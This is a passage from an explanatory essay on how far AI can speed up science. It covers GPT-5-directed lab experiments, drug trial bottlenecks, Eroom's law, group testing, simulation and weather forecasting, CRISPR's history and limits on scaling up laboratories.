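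Better software has already reduced this work. In *Eyewire II*, a map of the mouse retina, the first tracing was so good that correcting a cell took a median of two minutes for the simplest type and 41 minutes for one of the most complicated. A group of 111 people corrected more than 25,000 of an estimated 100,000 cells in 12 months. At those median times, the editing alone would take roughly four to seven person-years. This isn't directly comparable with the 44 person-years for the fly, because the animals, images and standards of completeness differ. Martinez and colleagues propose saving more work by estimating when further corrections would no longer change the overall picture of the network.

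A whole mouse brain has about 70 million nerve cells. If a human proofreader took 20 minutes to correct the tracing of each cell, the job would need about 13,000 person-years, so hardly anyone would attempt it. An AI system that corrected the tracings as well as an expert could make it possible. Somebody would still have to prepare and photograph the whole brain, and the number of electron microscopes would then limit the speed of mapping.

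### Letting AI direct the experiments

Until recently, AI mostly worked on data that biologists had already collected. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio reported that they had tested whether the language model GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning protocol. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes, human scientists carried them out and gave it the results, and it suggested more. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that this made cloning 79 times as efficient. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* reports that GPT-5 changed the timing and temperature and added two proteins, RecA and gp32, in a combination that nobody had explored for this purpose.

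Efficiency here means the number of correct clones from a given amount of DNA, not the speed of the work. In the 14-day example, a biologist who already gets enough clones would still spend seven days on cloning, but one whose cloning often fails could save weeks of repeats. The baseline was the standard protocol, so the 79 doesn't show how much an experienced biologist would have improved the protocol in the same number of attempts.

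A second experiment removed most of the human labour. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed 36,000 reactions over six months, R&D World reports. The cost of materials for a standard fluorescent protein fell by 40%, from a previous best of $698 per gram to $422, according to SynBioBeta. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* adds that each litre yielded 27% more protein.

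This is progress on a useful problem, but we can't tell how much of it came from GPT-5's reasoning. Robots that run about 200 reactions a day would probably have found improvements with an ordinary search algorithm too. Measuring GPT-5's contribution would require a comparison in which GPT-5, an ordinary search algorithm and a team of biologists each had the same robots and the same number of reactions. The result also covers only one protein.

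OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove this bottleneck. They do remove much of it in cell-free work, where nothing has to grow, but they can't make a mouse grow faster. Even when reactions are fast, the cost of materials may become the next limit. One of Ginkgo's founders expects reagents and other supplies to make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories.

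Practical limits can also lead a laboratory to change an experiment that an AI system proposes. Robin, a system from FutureHouse, was searching for a treatment for a common cause of blindness and proposed an experiment with cells taken directly from the retina. According to a reader of Blekhman's essay, the laboratory instead used a standard cell line because it was available and quicker. The search still produced a candidate treatment.

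### Models of whole cells

Biologists could avoid much of this work if they had a "virtual cell", a computer model that accurately predicts how a real cell will respond to a drug or a changed gene. McCarty wrote in late 2024 that more than a hundred scientists were working on one, at places such as the Arc Institute and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Early versions use data on which genes are active in a cell to predict how that activity will change. But he also noted that biologists couldn't reliably predict even whether *E. coli* would make a working protein from a particular plant gene without trying it.

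In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well seven deep-learning models could predict changes in a cell's gene activity after someone alters one or two of its genes, a task that a virtual cell would have to do well. None of the models beat very simple methods, such as adding the known effects of the two separate alterations. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to judge a cell model by its size or by the number of cells in its training data.

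The task is harder than AlphaFold's. A single predicted shape is often enough to be useful for a protein, but a cell's response depends on its type, its surroundings and when it is measured. Deleting each of the about 20,000 human protein-coding genes in 400 types of cell and measuring the effect at five different times would take 40 million measurements, even without deleting any genes in combination. Methods that test thousands of deletions in a single dish make this more feasible, at least for cells that grow well in dishes.

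Diseases are harder still, because they involve many kinds of cell and can take decades to develop. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that biologists have no equations for the body like those weather forecasters use for the atmosphere. It argues that a model can't simulate how a disease progresses if nobody has fully recorded that progression in a living body.

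## What limits the development of medicines?

Biologists can't yet simulate how a disease develops in the body, so companies have to test new drugs in people. These tests usually take longer than all the laboratory work before them. A company first picks a target, usually a protein whose activity it wants to change. It then finds a compound that changes that activity and tests the compound in cells and animals. If the results are good, the company runs three phases of trials in people and applies for approval from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

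The average times below come from BIO (2021), an American trade association for biotechnology companies. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Main question | Average time | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to help patients? | 3.6 years | 28% | 132 |
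| Phase III | Does it help in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 55% | 72 |
| Review | Does the regulator accept the evidence? | 1.3 years | 92% | 67 |

About one drug in 15 gets from Phase I to the market. In 2014 the rate was 10.4%, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The rate ranges from 4.5% in respiratory medicine to 19.1% in blood disorders, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*. Estimates also depend on the method of counting. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used data on more than 21,000 compounds, and several of its results differ from earlier estimates.

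Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. American inflation accounts for less than half of the increase. Deloitte blames more complicated trials and greater difficulty recruiting patients.

### Faster discovery, same trials

Suppose a drug takes five years to reach trials and seven years to get through them. If AI cut the first five years to one, the total would fall from 12 years to eight, making development 1.5 times as fast. Even if the first stage took no time at all, development would be only 1.7 times as fast.

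A cut of this size may be realistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that says it went from discovery to a candidate drug for lung scarring in 18 months, compared with the usual five or six years. But seven years is now optimistic for the trials, since the median time from the first trial in people to approval was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). If trials take ten years, saving four years before them would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

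Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saying that AI might cut the time to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. They warn that trials could still hold back overall productivity for a long time.

A shortage of drug candidates doesn't seem to be limiting the development of medicines. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. New approvals remain around 50 a year, according to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*. Testing ten times as many equally good candidates at once could eventually raise approvals tenfold, even if each drug still took a decade, but companies would need more patients, hospitals and money. A higher success rate would produce more medicines from the same number of candidates.

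### Eroom's law

The number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, which adds up to the hundredfold fall mentioned earlier. In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, to contrast it with Moore's law, the rapid improvement in computer chips over the same period.

Many of the tools of drug research improved quickly too. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list some of the gains:

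- A chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as one in the early 1980s.
- DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.
- Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to take less than a thousandth of the working hours.
- Testing a library of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

It is less clear whether the decline continued after 2010. An analysis that Scannell co-wrote in 2020 found that it had stopped, but according to Century of Bio, his more recent work shows it continuing.

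### A better test or a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that companies search through many more candidates than before but choose among them with tests that poorly predict results in patients. They measure a test's predictive validity by the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the candidates in exactly the right order, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

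Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients and a company takes only the best-scoring candidates into trials. Scannell and Bosley's formula gives the following chances that a chosen candidate works.

| Correlation with results in patients | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
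| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

If the correlation is 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 14% to 21%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 instead gives 23%. With a very poor test, even screening a hundred times as many candidates achieves little, because the company mostly finds ones that just do well on the test. Scannell and Bosley conclude that raising the correlation by 0.1, which many researchers would consider too small a change to notice, can help more than screening ten times, and sometimes a hundred times, as many candidates.

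Several mediocre tests can't replace one good test either. In another of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes a tenth of them. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests with correlations of 0.7, 33 candidates must be screened to find a good one, and with three tests with correlations of 0.6, 70 must be, because each extra test also rejects good candidates.

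They suspect that predictive validity has fallen over time because good disease models lead to good treatments. Companies then have less reason to keep researching those diseases, and move on to ones with worse models. This is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured the correlations, so the calculation shows only that a small fall in validity could explain Eroom's law. Even good models are not always enough. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the example of osteoporosis, where strong models exist but the cost of large trials deters investors.

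An AI system that better predicts which molecules will work is therefore much more useful than one that only proposes more of them. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell warns that training AI on data from poor models produces wrong answers faster. But some improvements in prediction need only a computer and existing data. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease.

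### Why a trial needs so many patients

Patients differ, and some get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. A trial therefore compares the average result in a group that gets the drug with the average in a group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The square-root rule for random errors applies here as it does in particle physics, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients.

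Let *d* be the difference the drug makes, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

16 / *d*² patients.

A trial of a drug with an effect size (*d*) of 0.2 needs about 800 patients, with 400 in each group. If the effect were twice as large, 200 patients in total would be enough.

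### Recruiting and waiting

Testing a drug on fewer patients shortens a trial's recruitment but not its follow-up. Suppose hospitals recruit 40 patients a month and follow each for 18 months. A trial with 800 patients takes 20 months to recruit and another 18 to finish, or 38 in total. If a better drug allowed a trial with only 200 patients, it would take 23 months. Opening four times as many sites for the 800-patient trial would save the same 15 months, but would also leave the follow-up at 18 months.

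Recruiting participants takes much of this time. Enrolment took 16.3 months on average in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). If three successive trials each took that long to fill, recruitment would account for about four of the ten years. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials also grew by three months in 2025. Companies use these gaps to analyse results, decide whether to continue and prepare the next trial.

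AI could help with most of this. It could search medical records for suitable patients, write trial plans and analyse results within hours. But patients still have to agree to take part, and companies with similar cancer drugs often compete for the same patients. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies, so it has an interest in describing the delays as fixable. Even so, halving the recruitment time in this example would cut the total from ten years to eight, without any change to the drug or the biology.

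### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether the benefit is real and worth having. Drugs that work very well get through trials faster. He thinks that if AI produced such drugs, each might get through in about a year.

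His example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which took an average of seven months to go from the first trial to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of nine years and four months for vaccines approved in the previous five years, according to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021). This was partly because the vaccines worked extremely well, but the speed also depended on how common infections were. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial had about 43,000 volunteers, of whom 170 had caught COVID-19 by the final analysis, 162 of them on the placebo. The trial had to be very large even though the vaccine was 95% effective, because fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill. If infections had been a tenth as common, the companies would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. Companies also overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for doses before the results were in.

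The FDA wanted half of the volunteers in the Covid vaccine trials to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose, and Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart. Amodei argues that the vaccines should have taken only about two months, but that would have required a weaker safety check.

Alzheimer's disease gets worse slowly, so it is a harder test of Amodei's argument. In the main trial of the drug lecanemab, 1,795 people took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale, those on the drug got worse by 1.21 points and those on the placebo by 1.66, so the drug slowed the decline by 27%. A drug that stopped the decline completely would have an effect 3.7 times as large, and an 18-month trial could detect it as reliably with about 130 people. With all 1,795 people, the difference between the groups would be as large after about five months as it was after 18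 months with lecanemab, if the decline is steady and the drug works at once. So Amodei is right that a much better drug could have a much shorter trial, even for this disease.

The argument is weaker for prevention. The changes in the brain begin a decade or more before the symptoms do. However good a drug is, a trial in healthy people can't show that it prevents illness until some of those on the placebo get ill. For a drug against ageing, the untreated group could take decades to decline, and Amodei agrees that researchers would need a faster way to learn whether such a drug works.

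Rare side effects also take many patients to detect, even when a drug's benefits are large. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators may accept more uncertainty about side effects when a drug saves many lives, but they are less likely to do so for a drug that healthy people would take for years.

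### What regulators can change

The FDA's review is a small part of the delay. If the FDA approved every application on the day it arrived, development, which takes 10.5 years on average, would be only 1.14 times as fast. The FDA affects development time more through the evidence it asks for, which determines how large and long the trials must be.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), at Harvard Law School, expects companies with many AI-designed candidates to press for smaller or shorter trials, or in some cases to skip traditional trials of whether the drug works. It warns that this could shift the remaining risk onto patients.

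Trials can be years shorter if they use a surrogate, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the result patients care about, such as survival. This only works if the surrogate predicts that result well. Doctors used to give heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. In 1989, a trial found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

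A blood marker of ageing would carry the same risk. AI could search decades of stored samples and health records for markers that predict how long people live. But a marker that predicts lifespan may not affect it, so a drug could improve the marker without extending anyone's life. Researchers would still have to follow people taking the drug for long enough to see whether they lived longer.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

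Santoro (2026) calls 2026 the first real test of whether AI-designed medicines help patients. He argues that AI has transformed the search for molecules, but that this search was never the most expensive stage of drug development or the stage where most drugs failed.

The trial results so far mostly fit this view. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that, among small and young drug companies, AI-enabled drugs had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above that of similar companies' other drugs. In Phase II they did about as well as the other drugs, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse.

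Phase I mainly tests safety, so it makes sense that better-designed molecules would do well there. Phase II is the first serious test of whether the company chose the right target, and Roland says most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that was already known. If Phase I success across the industry rose from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%.

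That would be a gain, but the evidence for it is weak. Roland acknowledges that the number of drugs is small. If 30 out of 40 had passed, for example, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Drugs for known targets may also be more likely to pass whether or not AI designs them. And a high pass rate in Phase I isn't always a good sign. Norstella reports that the industry's rate was above 75% in 2006–08 and has since fallen below 40%, partly because companies now stop weak drugs earlier.

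Results for individual drugs are mixed. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, the lung-scarring drug that reached the candidate stage in 18 months, has been tested in a Phase II trial with 71 patients. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20. This is promising, but the groups were very small. Insilico chose the compound in early 2021 and published these results in mid-2025, so the trials had already taken much longer than the discovery, and Phase III was still to come. In 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

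The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda said in December 2025 had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so not everyone would call it an AI drug. Its target was also well established, because a drug that acts on the same protein was already on sale.

All of these drugs come from older AI systems. Transformer similarly points out that people on social media credited AI with a cancer vaccine whose Phase I trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched. If trials keep taking ten years, a drug that enters Phase I at the end of 2026 will reach patients in about 2036.

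## How far can cheap thinking get round the need for experiments?

A trial for a slow disease takes years, however quickly somebody designs the drug. But better thinking can shorten slow research by helping scientists learn the same thing from fewer experiments and build equipment that runs experiments faster or in larger numbers. In the earlier formula for project time, *n* × (*a* + *w*), fewer rounds lower *n* and faster equipment lowers *w*.

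### Finding one hypothesis among 1,000

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium, and there is no evidence yet about which one. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average.

She needs only ten dishes of bacteria if she mixes the compounds. She numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary, as ten digits, each 0 or 1. The first dish gets every compound whose first digit is 1, the second dish gets every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the bacteria in a dish die, that digit of the working compound's number is 1, and if they survive, it is 0. The ten results give her the full number.

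She can also prepare all ten dishes on the same day, because none of them depends on the result of another. The table is based on an assumed 30 days per test.

| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One compound at a time | About 500 on average | 41 years |
| Ten mixtures, one after another | 10 | 10 months |
| Ten mixtures at once | 10 | 30 days |
| All 1,000 compounds separately, at once | 1,000 | 30 days |

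Reasoning has removed 490 tests but can't get the number below ten, because nine yes-or-no tests have only 512 possible patterns of results, too few to tell 1,000 compounds apart. The chemist would need fewer tests if earlier experiments had already narrowed the list: three would be enough for eight compounds. Three would also be enough for all 1,000 if each test had ten distinguishable results instead of two, so a better instrument could reduce the number of tests even where better reasoning couldn't.

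### When ten tests are not enough

The example assumes that the tests are never wrong. If each one is wrong a tenth of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. The chemist could repeat each test five times and take the majority result, which raises the chance to 92% but takes 50 tests. Cleverer schemes need fewer, but a nearly certain answer would take at least 19 on average. Repeating tests doesn't help when every test is wrong for the same reason, such as a contaminated bottle.

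Many experiments can't test several candidates together. To find out which of 1,000 predicted crystals will form, a chemist has to make each one separately, and a doctor can't give a patient 500 drugs at once. Even in a dish, one compound may block another. Without group tests, the chemist again needs 500 tests on average, and reasoning can help only with choosing which compounds to try first. If an AI system could always rank the right one in its top 20, she would need about ten tests. But it could do that only if earlier experiments had already provided evidence about which compounds were likely to work.

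The right answer also has to be on the list. Suppose compounds 3 and 5 both kill the bacterium. In binary, 3 ends in 011 and 5 ends in 101, so the last three dishes all come out as 1, which points to compound 7. An eleventh test, with compound 7 alone, would show that something was wrong but not what. The problem is worse with a list of theories. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and 1,000 of them point to a theory on the list, so if the true theory is missing, the answers will usually point to a false one.

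AI could reduce this risk by making the list longer. Where group tests work, doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one test, so a million hypotheses need only 20. Scientists with cheap cognitive labour could therefore consider many explanations that they would now leave out.

### How much can a mind infer from very little data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks people are extremely far from the limit on what anyone could learn from data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140 and Einsteins are common. Once a second, a star becomes brighter or dimmer, and over six weeks these changes encode a message of about four million bits. People work out that it is a picture of objects in a world with five dimensions. Further pictures arrive ten years apart, and by the fifth one people can predict nearly everything in it.

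Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But ten bits are enough to choose among 1,000 hypotheses, and an uncompressed webcam picture can easily contain seven million. He admits that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit is useless for learning about anything it isn't correlated with.

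A computational physicist relies on much the same exceptions in a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* After 20 video frames, the 21st adds almost nothing. They all show the apple accelerating downwards, but this would also happen if the ground pulled on everything equally, or if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. Two apples would not visibly attract each other. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a weak attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

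Some readers of the reply objected that general relativity fits the video as well as Newton's theory does and also has short equations, so a superintelligence might consider it early on. This is a good defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, since he claimed only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses. But thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out whether it is true. The physicist had illustrated the reply with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that computer programs, which used neither theory of gravity, had generated both.

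The same thing has happened with real data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein explained the known experiments on light about equally well. Lorentz thought that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, and that objects moving through it became shorter. Einstein's theory needed no ether and turned out to be much more fruitful. Reasoning can still be valuable when the data don't decide between two theories, because one may suggest better experiments than the other.

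Yudkowsky's defenders also have some real examples. The LessWrong discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* cites a robot scientist called Adam and a Cornell program that found laws of motion in recordings of moving objects. These show that a machine can find a law quickly when the data contain it. But people had already chosen the objects and recorded their motion, and Cavendish needed that kind of preparation too.

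How much a field could gain from better inference therefore depends on how much unused information its data contain. The ATLAS physicists got twice the expected significance out of collisions they had already analysed. Better inference can't help choose between two theories that predict the same result to within the error of every existing measurement.

### When can a simulation replace an experiment?

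Scientists can also simulate an experiment instead of running it, but they can rely on the result only if they know the laws that govern the system, have enough computing power to work out what those laws imply, and have measurements to check the answers against.

| What to simulate | Known laws? | Affordable calculation? | Measurements to check against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather over the next few days | Yes | Yes, with approximations | Yes, every day |
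| Electrons in a new crystal | Yes | Only with approximations | Yes, for similar crystals |
| A cell's response to a new drug | In part | Not from basic physics | For some cells and some drugs |
| Particles too heavy for any collider to make | No | Yes, for any one proposed theory | Very few |

Scientists sometimes know the laws that govern a system but can't calculate what those laws predict. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of atoms, and one equation describes how they behave. To solve it exactly for one pair on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, a computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Physicists use approximations instead. With a common one, a calculation for ten times as many electrons takes about 1,000 times as long, and the answer can still be badly wrong for some properties. An AI system might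 find a better approximation, but nobody knows how accurate one can be while remaining practical to compute.

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and came to rely on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. It could do this partly because it had already done more than 1,000 tests, whose results the simulations have to reproduce. DeBardeleben, who works at an American weapons laboratory, writes that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". He expects good simulations to make measurements more valuable, because a simulation can rule out the worst candidates before they use up time at a facility, and each new measurement shows where the simulation is reliable. Records of failed experiments would help in the same way, as long as they include the conditions under which the experiments were done.

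*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists computational biology and mathematics among the fields that AI would speed up most, because researchers can make progress in them through reasoning or simulation. That seems right for predicting protein shapes, because AlphaFold had an archive of protein structures to learn from, but it is much less clear for predicting how whole cells behave.

### What AI has changed in weather forecasting

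Weather forecasters have most of what a simulation needs, and AI has already changed their work. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, has long made its forecasts by solving the equations of physics on a grid. In February 2025 it also began regular forecasts with a neural network trained on past weather (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). In July it added a version that makes many slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. According to ECMWF, this version beats the physics-based system on many measures, by up to 20%, and runs more than ten times as fast. But its grid points are 31 kilometres apart instead of nine, so forecasters still need the physics-based system for fine detail.

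The network learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Pinnington (2026), a scientist at ECMWF, describes it as a blend of observations and physics covering more than 50 years. The network also needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere to start each forecast. ECMWF makes this estimate by combining an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and weather stations. The second version of the network, from 2026, still gets the estimate from the physics-based system.

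Pinnington also describes work on a network that would forecast directly from observations. If it succeeds, forecasters may no longer need the physics-based model, but they will need satellites and buoys as much as ever. So far, AI has greatly reduced the computing that forecasts require but has hardly reduced the need for measurements.

Chaos also limits how far ahead meteorologists can forecast the weather. Since the 1960s, most have put the limit for a particular day's weather at about two weeks. In the simple kind of chaos described earlier, each halving of the starting error extends the useful forecast by the same number of days. In the atmosphere, errors in small features such as a single thunderstorm grow faster than errors in large ones, so each halving may help less than the one before. If the first halving added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, even perfect measurements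 would add no more than ten days in total.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error in ten-day forecasts by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for about 27 days.

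A forecaster couldn't have made this adjustment at the time, because it requires knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another model, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. Their version of GraphCast also has grid points about 110 kilometres apart, which leaves out the small features whose errors grow fastest. The result is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit on forecasts of large-scale weather. It doesn't show that better reasoning could find the right starting conditions from today's observations, a question Vonich and Hakim leave open.

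### Could CRISPR have come 25 years earlier?

The other way to get round slow experiments is to invent better tools for them. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as DNA sequencing, or optogenetics, which lets scientists make a nerve cell fire by shining a light on it. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

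He gives three reasons. The same few people often make more than one of the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were small and cheap, so money was probably not the main constraint. And some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. His example is CRISPR. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s as part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

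The history is less simple than that:

- In 1987, researchers in Osaka reported strange repeated sequences in the DNA of *E. coli*. They didn't know what the sequences were for.
- In 2005, three groups reported that the DNA between such repeats often matches the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system.
- In 2007, scientists at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria become resistant to a virus by adding a piece of its DNA between the repeats.
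- In 2011, Emmanuelle Charpentier's group identified an essential component of the system that cuts the virus's DNA.
- In 2012, Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed how to make it cut any DNA they chose. Other groups edited human cells with it within months.

For the first 18 years, biologists didn't know they were looking at an immune system. They found out by comparing the sequences with viral sequences, few of which were known in 1987. An AI system that knew everything biologists had published by 1990 would probably not have made the connection.

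Better thinking could have helped more after that. Several journals rejected an early report of the match with viruses. A brilliant reader in 2005 might have guessed that a system which recognises virus DNA could be made to recognise other DNA, but somebody would still have had to find its components and test them. If better reasoning had cut the seven years from 2005 to 2012 to three, CRISPR would have arrived four years earlier, a big improvement but much less than 25 years.

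Amodei's other reasons are also open to doubt. People who have made one famous discovery get more money, better equipment and better students, which help them make another. There is stronger evidence for his view in the fact that many of the projects were cheap, which suggests that other researchers could have afforded them if they had thought of them.

### Ten times as many tools, after a delay

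Amodei expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment take time and some of this work has to be done in sequence. But he thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so scientists could work on many at once.

Working on many tools at once raises the number of discoveries per year, but only after a delay. Suppose scientists now start one major tool a year, each takes seven years to develop, and AI lets them start ten a year. For the first seven years, they would still finish only one a year, from the projects already under way. They would then finish ten a year, for a total of 37 over the decade instead of 100. If AI also cut development to two years, the total would be 82. Amodei's forecast for the first five to ten years therefore depends as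 much on how fast scientists can build and test tools as on how many they can think of.

Some tools take much longer to develop than others. CRISPR spread quickly because laboratories could order the molecules by post and use them with equipment they already had, whereas somebody has to build each new microscope. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for tools made of molecules.

McCarty agrees that tools matter but thinks biologists should first speed up experiments and learn more about how cells work. They could then build useful AI models of cells, which would make it easier to invent new tools. If he is right, many of the tools Amodei hopes for will have to wait for a lot of ordinary laboratory work.

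### How quickly could laboratories multiply?

Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay thought that AI could also rapidly expand the physical side of research, because systems much more capable than people could design robots, factories and power plants as well as experiments. One commenter expected that human-like robots alone would speed up experiments at least tenfold.

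Some of that gain would come from working nights and weekends, as robots in materials science already do, and buying more robots would raise the total further. With enough robots and laboratory space, scientists could test all 1,000 compounds separately in 30 days, as in the last row of the first table, and would not need the mixtures. Plenty of equipment can therefore make up the difference when compounds can't be tested in groups.

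But somebody has to build the equipment first. Construction can go much faster than usual when a government makes it a priority. In early 2020, workers in Wuhan put up a 1,000-bed hospital in about ten days, using prefabricated units. They could do this because the units and the medical equipment already existed or were in production. Better plans and quicker permits might shorten many building projects, but digging the tunnel for CERN's next collider would still take years.

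Supply chains can matter even more. If robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves every year, capacity would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years. If they also needed one component that nothing could replace, and its makers took three years to double their output, capacity would grow only tenfold. The most advanced computer chips may be such a component. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for the machines' mirrors. AI might design a substitute for a scarce component, but engineers would then have to test it and set up a factory to make it.

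The most extreme forecast in the LessWrong discussion was that energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beat the top human experts in 2027 and humanity went as fast as possible. That would take 33 doublings in eight years, or one about every three months. The resulting output would be roughly a million times the power that reaches the Earth as sunlight, so nearly all the power plants would have to be in space. The forecast doesn't break any law of physics, but a single component that took a year to make would be enough to prevent growth at that pace.

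More equipment also doesn't speed up work in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose chemists use the compound that kills the bacterium to design a second list of 1,000 compounds, use the best of those to design a third list, and so on up to a fifth. If each list takes 30 days to test, the work takes 150 days, whether the chemists have a thousand robots or a million. To finish sooner, they would need a faster test or enough insight to skip a list.

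One commenter hoped to escape most of these limits through nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could build things molecule by molecule. If such machines could make laboratory equipment from common materials, they would replace much of the supply chain. But nobody knows whether general-purpose versions are possible. Ordinary laboratories would also have to build the first ones, probably through a long series of experiments in which each design depended on how the last one had failed.

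## Do choosing, checking and deciding become the new limits?

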